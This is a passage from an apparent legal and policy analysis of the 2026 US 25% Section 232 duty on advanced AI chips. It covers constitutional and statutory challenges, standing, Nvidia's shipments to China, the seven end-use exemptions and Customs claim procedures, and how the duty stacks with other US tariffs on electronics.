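The case for the duty starts with the fact that the importer owes it when the chip arrives, whether or not the chip later leaves the country. The Congressional Research Service adds that the taxed chips and the exported chips may not be exactly the same group, because some chips for domestic use could owe the duty and American-made chips could go to China without it. The annex gives the first point some support, as the small data center shows. The second is only theoretical until a factory in the US makes such chips, although defenders could answer that the duty gives companies a reason to build one there.

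The government could not easily defend the 25% duty as a user fee, which the Export Clause permits when the charge roughly matches the cost of a service. The duty rises with the value of the chip, and the testing laboratory is a private business that charges for its own work. The administration does not appear to have argued that the duty is a user fee.

Sending the chips through the United States lets the government tax them as imports, but it also strengthens the constitutional objection to the tariff. Dong notes that some court decisions suggest the Export Clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, though the Supreme Court has not settled the point. Under the 2025 deal, H20s could have gone directly from Taiwan to China, which would have given the government a possible defense. That defense is weaker for H200s because they ship from the United States after testing.

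A court might not need to decide the constitutional question, because critics also raise two objections based on statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the licensing system, bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" a license application. Dong argues that the government is still charging such a fee and has only moved its collection from the licensing office to customs. Defenders can reply that the duty applies to imports under a separate law and that an exporter of American-made chips would not pay it. The Congressional Research Service found no court decisions interpreting the fee ban, so it is hard to predict which interpretation a court would adopt.

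The other statutory objection is that the duty may not fit the wording of Section 232, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a good. If the aim is to raise money from exports, the duty may not be adjusting imports in the sense Congress meant. Commerce was mainly concerned about American dependence on foreign chips, and a chip that stays only long enough for a test does little to increase that dependence. The government's best answer is probably Commerce's narrower finding that AI chip imports are a threat when they do not help build the American supply chain, because chips passing through on their way to China do not help build it.

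Precedent on Section 232 also helps the government. In 1976 the Supreme Court accepted that the law allows license fees on imports. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the court ruled that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not authorize tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents under Section 232, although a 2024 ruling that reduced deference to federal agencies may make them less likely to do so. None of this settles whether the president can use a valid tariff power to charge for an export license.

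### Who could bring a lawsuit

The Congressional Research Service identified only one lawsuit related to the duty in its March 2026 analysis. In January, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court, claiming that the export-control law forbids the payments. They asked for access to company records, not an order ending the arrangement, so the suit did not directly challenge the duty.

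Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, even though they bear the cost. If a court struck down the duty, the government could refuse the licenses, and the companies would lose the sales. Anyone else who sued would have to show that the arrangement had harmed them, a requirement known as standing.

Dong thinks many others could meet this requirement, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers who face higher prices or longer waits. He argues that the government granted the licenses because of the payments, so anyone harmed by the licensed sales can trace the harm to the payments. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain who would have standing.

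Nvidia's later disclosures affect some of these theories. The company reports that it has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. This makes it harder for a Chinese buyer to claim that the duty raised its costs, but it helps Dong's argument that states could sue over lost tax revenue, because absorbing the tariff reduces Nvidia's taxable income. Anyone making a claim based on competition or scarce supply would have to account for how few chips Nvidia has shipped.

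### Licenses, shipments and duty collected

According to Nvidia, the US government began granting licenses in February 2026 to ship "small amounts" of H200 chips to specific customers based in China. The Chinese government restricted the sales, and Nvidia had made only a fraction of the permitted shipments by late August. Nvidia's account does not include the number of licenses or chips. Washington had begun granting licenses for the H20 in August 2025, but Chinese restrictions also left Nvidia unable to sell its stock of those chips.

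Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its 2027 financial year (to 26 July 2026). The charge was for excess stock and purchase commitments after demand fell, not for duty.

In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that H200 shipments to China had brought in less than 1% of data-center revenue in the latest quarter. Total data-center revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments brought in less than $890 million. Kress also said these sales were lowering the company's overall profit margin. Absorbing a 25% duty would have that effect, though she did not name the duty as the cause.

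If Nvidia imported all of those chips during the quarter and declared them at their full sale price, these figures imply a duty of less than about $223 million. The actual amount could be far lower, because "less than 1%" may mean much less and the import value may be below the sale price. The estimate leaves out AMD and any duty on chips for other destinations.

The conclusion that the duty fell mainly on China-bound chips is based on the design of the rules and Nvidia's statements, because no public data break down the taxed chips by destination. U.S. Customs and Border Protection should know how much duty it has collected, since taxed goods have their own heading, 9903.79.01, but it does not appear to have published a total. Nvidia includes tariffs in its cost of revenue without listing this duty separately.

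Nvidia did not expect the trade to grow soon. In its forecast for the quarter ending in October, it assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China.

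## The seven exemptions and how importers claimed them

An importer owes no chip duty on a covered chip or server that is for one of seven uses in the United States. Most American buyers fall under at least one of these uses, but an established company with a data center below 100 megawatts (MW) may not. The importer claims the exemption when the goods enter the country and is liable for the duty if the claim proves wrong.

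The annex to Proclamation 11002, as printed in the Federal Register, gives each use its own heading but defines only three of them.

| Heading | Exempt use | Definition in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | US data centers | More than 100 MW of new load dedicated to certain AI work |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements performed in the US | None |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development in the US | Three kinds of systematic study or application of knowledge |
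| 9903.79.06 | Use by startups in the US | An "emerging growth company" under securities law |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics in the US, outside data centers | None, but five examples |
| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry in the US, outside data centers | None, but two examples |
| 9903.79.09 | US public sector | None |

Heading 9903.79.02, which covers goods that fail the technical test, also has a zero rate, but it is not an end-use exemption. An importer can use it for a gaming PC regardless of what the buyer plans to do with it. To get a zero rate on an H200 SXM module, an importer needs one of the other seven headings and evidence of the module's end use.

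Exempt goods are easily confused with goods the tariff doesn't cover. Gastelum writes that one of the seven exemptions covers most of what a general electronics importer brings in, presumably meaning consumer electronics. Most of those goods contain no chip inside the performance windows, so they either belong under 9903.79.02 or have a tariff code that the annex doesn't list.

### Data centers

Under the annex, a facility counts as a US data center if it "requires" more than 100 MW of new load (electricity demand) "dedicated" to training AI models, inference (running a trained model), simulation or making synthetic data. Synthetic data is artificial data that developers often use to train other models.

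A site therefore qualifies only if its load is new, exceeds 100 MW and is dedicated to the listed kinds of AI work. Ordinary web hosting, storage and business software do not count.

The wording comes from an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up permits for large construction projects. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a "Data Center Project" in the same words. The "new load" test suits a permitting rule, since every project seeking a permit is new. It is harder to apply to a tariff, because companies also import chips for sites that have been running for years.

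The executive order also has a broader category of "qualifying projects", which can qualify through a $500 million spending commitment, a national security purpose or designation by a cabinet secretary. The tariff has no such alternatives, but they would not obviously help a small data center, because the order's definition of a data center project requires more than 100 MW.

The 100 MW threshold is high. According to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, traditional data centers need 5 to 10 MW, while companies now build advanced "hyperscale" data centers, the kind the largest cloud companies run, to support 200 MW. If each accelerator needs about 1.5 kW, including power for its share of the server and cooling (an assumption for illustration), 100 MW would run about 67,000 accelerators.

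The following cases apply the definition to different sites:

| Site | New AI load | Does the data-center exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New 300 MW campus, all for AI | 300 MW | Yes |
| New 300 MW campus, 80 MW for AI and the rest for ordinary cloud services | 80 MW | No |
| New 40 MW facility, all for AI | 40 MW | No |
| Existing 80 MW site adding 120 MW for AI | 120 MW | Probably |
| Existing 200 MW AI site adding 50 MW | 50 MW | Doubtful |
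| Existing 150 MW AI site changing its chips without using more power | None | Doubtful |

The 300 MW AI campus is the easy case, and the exemption seems designed for projects like it. Even so, the annex does not define "facility", so a campus of four separate 75 MW buildings qualifies only if Customs treats them as one facility. The annex also does not explain how to treat construction in stages, where a company might switch on 60 MW in the first year and the other 240 MW later. The word "requires" suggests that the planned total counts, but a cautious importer would want the power contract and building plans on file for the first shipment.

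The last two rows depend on what "new" means. If it means new since some date, a site that opened in 2025 might still qualify, but the annex gives no date. If it means load that the imported chips add, an operator that replaces old chips adds little or none. An existing site has a better claim under the exemption for repairs and replacements.

The data center exemption depends on where the goods will be used, and the importer does not have to own the data center. A server manufacturer can claim it for machines it has sold to a cloud company.

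### Repairs and replacements

Heading 9903.79.04 exempts goods for "repairs or replacements performed in the United States". It has no size threshold and does not exclude data centers. If an H200 module fails at an existing site, the operator can import a replacement free of the chip duty, whether the site uses 10 MW or 500 MW.

A smaller operator, such as the owner of a 40 MW facility, might therefore pay the 25% tariff on every module it installs at the start and nothing on the modules that later replace them.

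Upgrades are less certain to qualify. If an operator removes thousands of working H100s and installs H200s, the H200s are replacements in the ordinary sense of the word. But the annex pairs "replacements" with "repairs", which suggests substitutes for broken or worn-out parts. A broad reading would let any company with old accelerators refit a whole site without paying the tariff, and would make the 100 MW threshold matter much less. The annex doesn't settle the point, and Customs added no definition in its January guidance.

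Spare parts raise a similar problem. An operator that imports 50 extra modules for future repairs may not use some of them for years, or at all.

### Research and development

The annex defines research and development as any of three activities:

- systematic, intensive study aimed at greater knowledge or understanding of a subject
- systematic study aimed at applying new knowledge to meet a recognized need
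- systematic application of knowledge to produce useful materials, devices, services or methods, including the design and improvement of prototypes and new processes

This definition is broad enough that a university physics group could use the exemption, and so could a drug company that uses AI to search for new compounds. Training a new AI model would plausibly count too. Running a finished model for paying customers fits the definition less easily, although an importer could argue that it applies knowledge to produce a useful service.

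The exemption is for research "involving these chips", which could mean research on the chips or research that uses them. The second reading better fits the definition, which covers the study of any subject.

The annex does not specify how much of a chip's time must go to research. A company might train models on a cluster at night and use it to serve customers during the day. The data-center definition requires "dedicated" load, but the research exemption has no similar word, so an importer could at least argue that chips for a mixed-use cluster qualify.

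### Startups

Under the duty, a startup is an "emerging growth company" as defined in the Securities Act. Congress created the category in the JOBS Act of 2012 to give smaller companies lighter disclosure rules when they sell shares to the public. The main test is annual gross revenue, with an original ceiling of $1 billion that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must adjust for inflation every five years. The SEC raised the ceiling to $1.07 billion in 2017 (SEC, *Inflation Adjustments Under Titles I and III of the JOBS Act*, 2022) and to $1.235 billion in 2022 (Davis Polk, *EGC revenue cap raised to $1.235 billion*). The 2022 ceiling still applied in August 2026, and the next adjustment was due in 2027.

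A company with $1.2 billion in yearly revenue could qualify as a startup, though most people would not call it one. The revenue test has no age limit, so a private company founded decades ago could also qualify. After going public, a company can keep the status for up to five years.

A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework* notes that a company also loses the status if it issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt securities, such as ordinary bonds, over three years. This could matter for young companies that build AI data centers, because they often borrow heavily to buy chips and could lose their exemption even with modest revenue.

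In 2026 the SEC proposed simplifying its categories of public companies. The proposal would keep the statutory "emerging growth company" status, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), so it would not by itself change which companies count as startups for the chip duty.

The heading covers goods "for use by" startups, so a large manufacturer can import servers for a startup customer. It is less clear whether a large cloud company could use the exemption for chips it owns and rents to startups. Both the startups and the cloud company would be using the chips, and the company's customers could change from hour to hour.

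### Consumer electronics, industry and the public sector

The consumer exemption covers "non-data center consumer electronics applications". The annex gives gaming, personal computing, professional visualization, workstations and automotive uses as examples. The industrial exemption covers "non-data center civil industrial applications", with factory robotics and industrial machinery as examples. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out that both are notably broad and that the tariff action does not define them further.

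The consumer exemption has little effect under the present duty because hardly any consumer product contains an H200 or MI325X. A workstation with one of these accelerators is the most likely exception. The exemption would matter far more if the president extended the duty to ordinary chips without changing the exemptions.

The words "non-data center" exclude some uses that otherwise resemble the examples. A company that streams video games from its own servers is in the gaming business, but its servers are in a data center. A carmaker's use of a cluster of H200s to train self-driving software is excluded for the same reason, though the carmaker could probably claim the research exemption.

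The word "civil" presumably leaves out military production. A private defense contractor that wants H200s for a weapons factory might have to rely on the public-sector exemption instead.

The exemption for "United States public sector applications" has no definition or examples. It does not exclude data centers, so a government agency could use it for a server room of any size. In ordinary usage, the public sector includes state and local government as well as federal agencies. State bodies need the exemption because under customs regulations they have no constitutional immunity from import duties. The annex does not specify whether a private company that runs servers under a government contract qualifies, but the word "applications" suggests that what the machines are used for matters more than who owns them.

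### The gap for smaller data centers

For example, an established company with $3 billion in annual revenue might build a privately owned 40 MW data center, fill it with H200 SXM servers, and use it to run AI services for business customers.

The site is too small for the data-center exemption. It is also new, so the servers are not replacements. The company earns too much to count as a startup, and its customers are private businesses, so the public-sector exemption does not apply. Running a finished service is at best a weak case for the research and development exemption. The consumer and industrial exemptions exclude data centers. The company would therefore probably owe 25% on every server.

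The company has one argument based on the wording. The annex defines a "U.S. data center" as a site with more than 100 MW of new AI load. If "data center" had the same meaning in the consumer and industrial headings, a 40 MW site would not be a data center, and the exclusion would not apply to it. But those headings do not use the full defined term, and in ordinary English a 40 MW building full of servers is a data center. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would still have to show a consumer-electronics or industrial use, which would be easier for a factory's own server room than for a general AI service.

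Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| Change to the 40 MW facility | Possible exemption |
|---|---|
| The owner has $900 million in revenue and meets the other startup conditions | Startups |
| The owner uses the site to develop new models | Research and development |
| A state government runs it for its own agencies | Public sector |
| The owner replaces failed modules after opening | Repairs and replacements |
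| The owner expands it by 110 MW, all for AI | Data centers, for the expansion |

At the 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator assumed earlier, a 40 MW site could hold more than 26,000 accelerators. If each had a declared value of $32,000 (an invented price), the duty would be more than $210 million. A company building a 300 MW site would pay no duty on the same chips.

The company could avoid the duty by buying H100s or B200s, which are outside the performance windows and need no exemption. This option reduces the harm to smaller operators and may explain why the gap has attracted little attention.

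### The Commerce Secretary's power to add exemptions

Clause 3 of the proclamation also exempts "other uses" that the Secretary of Commerce finds would strengthen the US technology supply chain or domestic capacity to make products from semiconductors. The Secretary decides which factors are relevant, but must consider the national security threat and the purpose of the proclamation. He could use this open-ended power to exempt data centers below 100 MW, for example, without a new proclamation.

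He does not appear to have used it by August 2026. The annex has no heading for "other uses", so importers would need a new heading, or a change to an existing one, to claim that exemption. On 5 August, Gastelum found the nine original headings, 9903.79.01 to 9903.79.09, unchanged. On 27 August, Stan listed the same seven exempt uses.

The clause lets the Secretary add exempt uses but does not mention removing any of the seven. The president wrote those into the proclamation, so he would presumably have to act again to end one.

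### Making a claim at entry

An importer claims an exemption by listing its heading with the good's ordinary tariff code on the entry summary, the filing that Customs uses to assess duty. No one has to approve the use in advance.

Many importers file through a customs broker, who has to know which heading to use. On one broker's form, Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), the importer describes the goods and ticks one of two boxes. The first is for goods that meet the technical test and are subject to the 25% tariff. The second is for goods that fail the test or are exempt, and the importer writes in the heading to use. The form can cover a single shipment or all shipments over a period of up to a year. Someone at the company certifies that the statements are true to the best of their knowledge. The form has no space for a data center's address or power capacity, or for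 the name of the final user.

This example shows the same shipment with and without an exemption. A company imports ten servers, each with eight H200 SXM modules and a declared value of $320,000 (again an invented price).

| | No exemption | Data-center exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 8471.50 | 8471.50 |
| Chapter 99 heading | 9903.79.01 | 9903.79.03 |
| Declared value | $3,200,000 | $3,200,000 |
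| Ordinary duty | $0 | $0 |
| Chip duty | 25% × $3,200,000 = $800,000 | $0 |

If six of the servers were going to a 300 MW AI campus and four to the company's 40 MW facility, the importer would have to declare the two groups separately. It would owe the 25% tariff on the four servers, or $320,000. Other tariffs could apply to either group, as the next section explains.

Distributors have a harder time claiming an exemption than companies that import for their own use. A distributor that imports servers for stock may not yet know who will buy them, in which case it cannot honestly name an exempt use.

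### What proof Customs asked for

Customs listed the headings and their rates in its January guidance but did not ask importers for any particular evidence of use, as White & Case noted at the time. The proclamation required the Secretary of Commerce to decide whether importers must file end-use certificates, and to publish any changes. Troutman Pepper Locke expected such a requirement, but none appears to have followed by early August, when Gastelum was still referring importers to the January guidance.

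Customs has general rules for goods whose duty rate depends on their actual use. White & Case give farm machinery as an example. According to *Circumstances in which applicable* in the eCFR, an online copy of the federal regulations, the rules apply to all such goods unless a more specific rule replaces them. On this wording they should cover the chip exemptions, although Customs did not mention these rules in its guidance.

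An importer has to meet three conditions, set out in CustomsMobile's *Conditions required to be met*. It must intend the exempt use when the goods arrive, someone must then use the goods that way, and the importer must supply proof within three years of entry. The procedure has five steps:

1. The importer declares the intended use at entry. Filing under the exempt heading can count as the declaration, but FindLaw's *Declaration of intent* shows that Customs must demand a written one if it is not satisfied.
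2. The importer deposits no duty if proof of use would make the goods duty-free.
3. Customs delays liquidation, its final calculation of the duty, until it has the proof or the three years run out.
4. The importer files a certificate from someone who knows how the goods were used, such as the end user. One certificate can cover many shipments if the importer lists the goods in each.
5. Customs closes the entry free of duty if the proof is satisfactory. If the importer has not filed any, Customs charges the full rate.

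The importer also has to keep detailed records of use for three years after liquidation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) gives the full procedure, and the 2025 and 2026 copies of several of these rules have the same requirements.

If these rules apply, a claim made in January 2026 could stay open until January 2029. No importer had reached the three-year deadline by August 2026, so it was too early to know how strictly Customs would check the claims.

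Gastelum advises importers to prepare a statement of use for each claim without waiting for a request, and to have it signed before entry by the person who decides how the company will use the goods. A general statement that the company sells consumer electronics would not be enough. For a data center, useful evidence would presumably include the power contract, the share of the load set aside for AI, and records showing where each server went.

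### Mistakes and changes of use

Under the actual-use rules, an importer that forgets to claim an exemption at entry may not be able to claim it later. In *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 1401-2013-100034* (2014), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruled against a company that had wrongly classified tobacco from India as cigar filler. Months after importing the tobacco, the company tried to move it to a code for products other than cigarettes and offered letters from its buyers as proof. CBP refused because the company had not declared that use at entry. The company blamed its broker for part of the confusion, but CBP held that a broker's error was no excuse. CBP relied on *Tradewind Farms*, a 2007 Court of International Trade decision that an importer must declare the use when the goods enter.

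The same reasoning could apply to an importer that confuses 9903.79.02 with the end-use exemptions. Suppose a company uses the wrong datasheet speed for its H200 SXM servers, concludes that they are outside the performance windows and files under 9903.79.02. If Customs later corrects the calculation, the company may be unable to claim the data-center exemption instead, even if every server went to a 300 MW AI campus, because its original claim was about the chip and not its use.

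A company that chose the wrong use heading might have a better chance. In the tobacco ruling, CBP distinguished earlier cases in which importers had entered farm equipment under one agricultural code and later sought another. The first code had already shown that they intended an agricultural use.

The importer also owes the duty if a claim fails. Under eCFR's *Entry of Merchandise*, import duty is a personal debt of the importer, which only full payment can discharge unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. The importer remains liable even if Customs let the goods through by mistake, or if a broker received the importer's payment and never passed it on.

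This creates a risk for companies that import servers and sell them. Suppose a manufacturer imports the ten servers for a 300 MW campus and claims the exemption, but the buyer installs them at a 40 MW site instead. The exempt use never happened, so Customs could charge the manufacturer $800,000, even though it no longer owns the servers. The manufacturer could try to recover the money from the buyer if their contract allowed it, but Customs would not have to wait for the outcome.

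The exemption is less clear when the use changes after installation, for example if the buyer runs the servers at the campus for a year and then sells them to a smaller operator. The general rules require proof that the exempt use took place but set no minimum duration. The manufacturer could reasonably argue that it had met the conditions, especially if Customs had already accepted its proof and closed the entry. If the buyer had planned the resale from the start, Customs could question whether the servers were ever really meant for the campus.

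## Other tariffs on chips, servers and devices in August 2026

A good that did not owe the chip duty could still owe other special tariffs. In late August 2026 most chips, computers and phones from outside China probably owed none, because the government had largely carried over an April 2025 exemption for electronics. An AI server could also enter free. The exemption did not cover game consoles, so a console from China probably owed 12.5%.

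### The April 2025 exclusion for electronics

On 2 April 2025 Trump ordered "reciprocal" tariffs on goods from most countries. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents economic powers in a national emergency. The order made an exception for semiconductors but did not define them. On 11 April the administration published the tariff codes it had in mind, which Thompson Coburn's *Trump Administration Clarifies Scope Of "Semiconductor" Exclusion From Baseline And Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025) reproduces. They cover:

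- all computers under heading 8471, including servers and laptops, and computer parts under 8473.30
- smartphones, and network equipment such as switches
- solid-state storage, flat-panel display modules and computer monitors
- all integrated circuits under heading 8542, and many simpler semiconductor devices, such as diodes and transistors
- chipmaking machines under heading 8486

The exclusion applied retroactively from 5 April, so importers could correct entries they had already filed. Game consoles have their own code, 9504.50, which was not on the list.

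The reciprocal tariffs' exception for "semiconductors" came to include finished laptops and phones, as well as all three tariff codes that the chip duty later used. AI servers and accelerator boards were therefore already exempt from the reciprocal tariffs when the chip duty began in January 2026.

The exclusion did not apply to Trump's other emergency tariffs. He had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, which he linked to fentanyl trafficking, and he later added tariffs on Brazil and India. A company importing laptops from China, for example, did not owe the reciprocal tariff but still owed the fentanyl tariff.

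### The February 2026 ruling and the temporary 10% tariff

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which ended all of these emergency tariffs. Customs stopped collecting them on 24 February. *Understanding the New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) explains that the president's order ending them did not affect Section 232 duties, including the chip duty, or duties under Section 301, a separate trade law.

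The ruling made little difference to servers from Taiwan, because the April 2025 list had already exempted them from the reciprocal tariff. It had more effect on game consoles and on electronics from China, which had been subject to at least one of the emergency tariffs.

Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a 10% tariff on goods from all countries, which began the day the old ones stopped. He used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs to deal with international payments problems for up to 150 days unless Congress extends them. IBISWorld's *Tariff Policy Update 2026* (2026) lists "certain electronics" among the exemptions. According to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026), importers did not have to pay the 10% tariff on top of a Section 232 duty.

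That tariff expired on 24 July, as new duties under Section 301 took effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026). So in late August, neither the reciprocal tariffs nor the 10% tariff applied to any imports.

### The July 2026 duties on 60 economies

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against unfair foreign practices that burden American commerce. In July 2026 USTR (2026) used it against 60 economies that, in its view, had failed to ban imports made with forced labor or to enforce such a ban. Importers owe the resulting duties, called the forced-labor duties, whether or not a product was made with forced labor.

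The rate depends on the country of origin. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Guidance* (2026) gives these rates for some of the places that make electronics:

| Origin | Forced-labor duty if no exemption applies |
|---|---|
| China, Vietnam, Thailand | 12.5% |
| Mexico, Malaysia, India | 10% |
| Taiwan | Enough to bring the total with the ordinary duty to 10% |
| South Korea, Japan | Enough to bring the total with the ordinary duty to 12.5% |

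The last two rows describe a cap. If a Taiwanese good has an ordinary duty of 4%, the importer pays another 6%, and if the ordinary duty is 10% or more, the importer pays nothing extra. The cap doesn't lower the added tariff on chips and computers, because their ordinary duty is generally zero. Without an exemption, the importer of a Taiwanese server would owe the full 10%.

The duties apply to less than the 99.4% of American imports that USTR says the action covers, because many of those imports are exempt. The figure is the share of imports that comes from the 60 economies, according to TrendForce's *US June Durable Goods Orders Edge Up 0.3%*.

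#### Whether electronics were exempt

The evidence is good for chips and fairly good for computers and phones. In June 2026 USTR's *Notice of Determinations and Request for Comments* (2026) proposed to exempt, among other things, products whose taxation "could cause economy-wide disruptions". The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, responded on 6 July by listing the exempt codes it wanted USTR to keep. The list includes laptops, desktop computers, code 8471.50 (which also covers servers), graphics cards, smartphones and integrated circuits. It covers almost the same tariff headings as the April 2025 exclusion.

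The same letter asked USTR to exempt game consoles, so they were not exempt under the proposal. Headsets, printers, chargers and power adapters were not exempt either. A company could therefore import a laptop free of the duty but still owe it on a separate shipment of chargers.

USTR changed the list before the duties took effect. According to Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026), USTR narrowed the exemptions for some chemicals and added 471 product exclusions negotiated in connection with trade agreements. The additions include chipmaking equipment. Steptoe does not report that USTR removed computers or phones, and concludes that the administration largely kept the exemptions from the earlier tariffs. TrendForce reports that semiconductors remained exempt under the final action.

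Laptops and servers were therefore probably exempt in August, but an importer would need to check the exact code. The final codes are in Annex II of USTR's notice, according to *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 US Trading Partners*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Table A of that annex applies to every country, and other tables apply to particular trading partners. Taiwan has its own exemptions, but the Customs guidance gives none for China, Vietnam or South Korea. A console from China could therefore be exempt only under one of the general exemptions, and nothing suggests that USTR granted the trade group's request.

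#### Goods from Mexico

The duty also does not apply to products of Mexico that enter duty-free under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). Many AI servers come from Mexico, and the GB300 rack in the March customs ruling qualified for the agreement's preferential terms.

An importer still has to check the server's country of origin. The exemption is for a "product of Mexico", and Customs can use one test to decide whether a server is one and another to decide whether it qualifies for preferential terms under the USMCA. If Customs treated a server assembled in Mexico as a product of Taiwan, the Mexican exemption would not apply, and the importer would have to rely on the general exemption for computers.

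#### American chips in foreign devices

Importers can reduce the forced-labor duty on some products that contain American parts. Heading 9802.00.80 covers articles assembled abroad from American components, and Customs charges the duty on the article's value minus the value of those components. Suppose a console from China is declared at $300 and contains $40 of American-made chips that meet the heading's conditions. The duty is 12.5% of $260, or $32.50, instead of $37.50.

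The forced-labor duties may also be harder to overturn than the tariffs they replaced. Steptoe notes that Section 301 expressly authorizes duties, and that USTR investigated, held hearings and took comments before imposing them. A separate Section 301 case on excess manufacturing capacity was still pending in August. It led to a November proposal that exempted servers, PCs and chips but not consoles, according to Mint.

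### Older duties on Chinese electronics

Goods from China face an older set of Section 301 duties, which the first Trump administration imposed over China's technology-transfer practices. The court ruling on IEEPA did not affect them. Logistics Plus' *Summary of Section 301 Duties on Products of China* (2025) lists the first three rounds, known as tranches:

| Tranche | Trade covered | Start | Rate |
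|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $34 billion | July 2018 | 25% |
| 2 | $16 billion | August 2018 | 25% |
| 3 | $200 billion | September 2018 | 10%, then 25% from May 2019 |

The Biden administration kept these duties and raised some of them. USTR's *Notice of Modification* (2024) announced the increases after a four-year review. The rate on Chinese semiconductors rose from 25% to 50% on 1 January 2025.

In December 2025 USTR completed another case, about China's efforts to dominate the semiconductor industry. It set the new duty at zero for 18 months and scheduled an increase for June 2027, at a rate to be announced later. Importers of Chinese chips therefore owed no extra duty under that case in August 2026, although the older duties still applied.

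These duties depend on the origin of the imported product, not the origin of its parts. An importer can owe the older duty on a Chinese memory chip shipped alone. If a factory in Vietnam puts the same chip in a laptop, and Customs treats the laptop as Vietnamese, the importer does not owe that duty on the chip.

Tariffs on Chinese devices vary more by product. In 2019 the administration planned duties on another group of goods, including laptops, smartphones and game consoles, but suspended them before they took effect. Servers and accelerator boards can fall under other tranches or under product exclusions, so their duty depends on the full ten-digit tariff code. The *Atlas Power* case arose from a dispute over how to classify cryptocurrency-mining boards.

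The older duties were still in force at the end of August. A notice scheduled for publication on 2 September updates four of their product exclusions to match new statistical codes (USTR, 2026). The forced-labor duty is charged on top of the older duties. Juno Logistics' *United States Imposes New Section 301 Tariffs on Imports from 60 Economies* (2026) explains that an exemption from the forced-labor duty does not remove any older duty that applies to Chinese goods.

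### Duties on metals and polysilicon

Trump's Section 232 duties on steel, aluminum and copper also cover some products made from those metals. The duties apply to a product only if its tariff code is covered, so the metal parts in nearly every server and laptop do not by themselves make those devices taxable.

The metals tariffs overlap with electronics most clearly on cables. The Consumer Technology Association describes cables under heading 8544 as already subject to Section 232 tariffs, so a data center that imports its cabling separately may owe a metals duty on it even if its servers enter duty-free.

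It is harder to establish how far the metals duties applied to computers and consoles in August, because the rules changed in April 2026 and Trump adjusted them again in June. International Trade Insights' *Trade Newsletter June 2026* (2026) links to an account of lower rates for some farm, industrial, and heating and cooling equipment. An importer of electronics would need to check the product's code against the June rules.

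Polysilicon, the purified silicon from which manufacturers make wafers for chips and solar cells, was not yet subject to its new duty. Trump signed a Section 232 proclamation on 6 August, but the measures were due to begin on 4 December, as The Korea Times' *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026) reported. They consist of a 15% duty on products derived from polysilicon and the following minimum import prices:

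| Product | Minimum price |
|---|---|
| Polysilicon | $21 per kilogram |
| Ingots and wafers | $100 per kilogram |
| Solar cells | $0.22 per watt |
| Solar modules | $0.38 per watt |

These products come early in the chip supply chain. The measures could raise costs for American chip factories that import wafers, but the minimum prices do not apply to processors, memory chips or computers.

### The rule against stacking

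Stacking means charging several special tariffs on the same good. The duties are added together, so two 25% duties on a $32,000 board come to $16,000.

Proclamation 11002 limits stacking for goods that pay the chip duty. In its January instructions, U.S. Customs and Border Protection lists the tariffs that do not apply to a good properly entered under heading 9903.79.01, the heading for taxed chips and servers:

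- Section 232 duties on steel, aluminum and copper, including products made from them
- Section 232 duties on cars, trucks and their parts
- the emergency tariffs on Canada and Mexico
- the reciprocal tariffs, and the emergency tariffs on Brazil and India

Law firms disagreed about whether the Brazil tariff belonged on this list. As Customs applied the annex, importers who paid the chip duty on a good did not owe the Brazil tariff on it, and they could claim this exemption under heading 9903.01.83. The question lost its importance when the emergency tariffs ended in February. A new 25% duty on Brazil under Section 301 took effect on 22 July and covers many Brazilian goods, with some exceptions, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The January list does not include this duty because it was written before the duty existed.

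The list also omits the older Section 301 duties on Chinese goods. The importer of an H200 board made in China could owe both the chip duty and a Section 301 duty, unless a product exclusion applied.

#### Goods that did not pay the chip duty

The rule protects only goods that pay the 25% tariff. It does not protect a server that enters at zero under the data-center exemption, or a gaming PC that enters under 9903.79.02 because its chips are outside the performance windows.

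Suppose a metals duty of 10% applied to an H200 SXM server declared at $320,000. (The rate is invented, and it is unclear whether any metals duty covers such servers.)

| | Chip duty | Metals duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with no exempt use | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Server for a large AI data center | $0 | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The exemption still saves money in this case, but less than $80,000. If the other duties came to more than 25%, the exempt server would cost more to import than the taxed one.

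Before the February ruling, importers could similarly owe the emergency tariff on Mexico for a Mexican server that did not qualify under the USMCA if it was exempt from the chip duty, but not if they paid that duty.

The gap had little effect on the reciprocal tariffs, because the April 2025 exclusion separately exempted computers and their parts. Under the Customs instructions for accelerator boards in 8473.30, an importer who paid the chip duty on a board claimed an exemption from the reciprocal tariff for Section 232 goods, under heading 9903.01.33. An importer who did not pay the chip duty could use heading 9903.01.32, which covered excluded electronics.

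#### The stacking rule in the July duties

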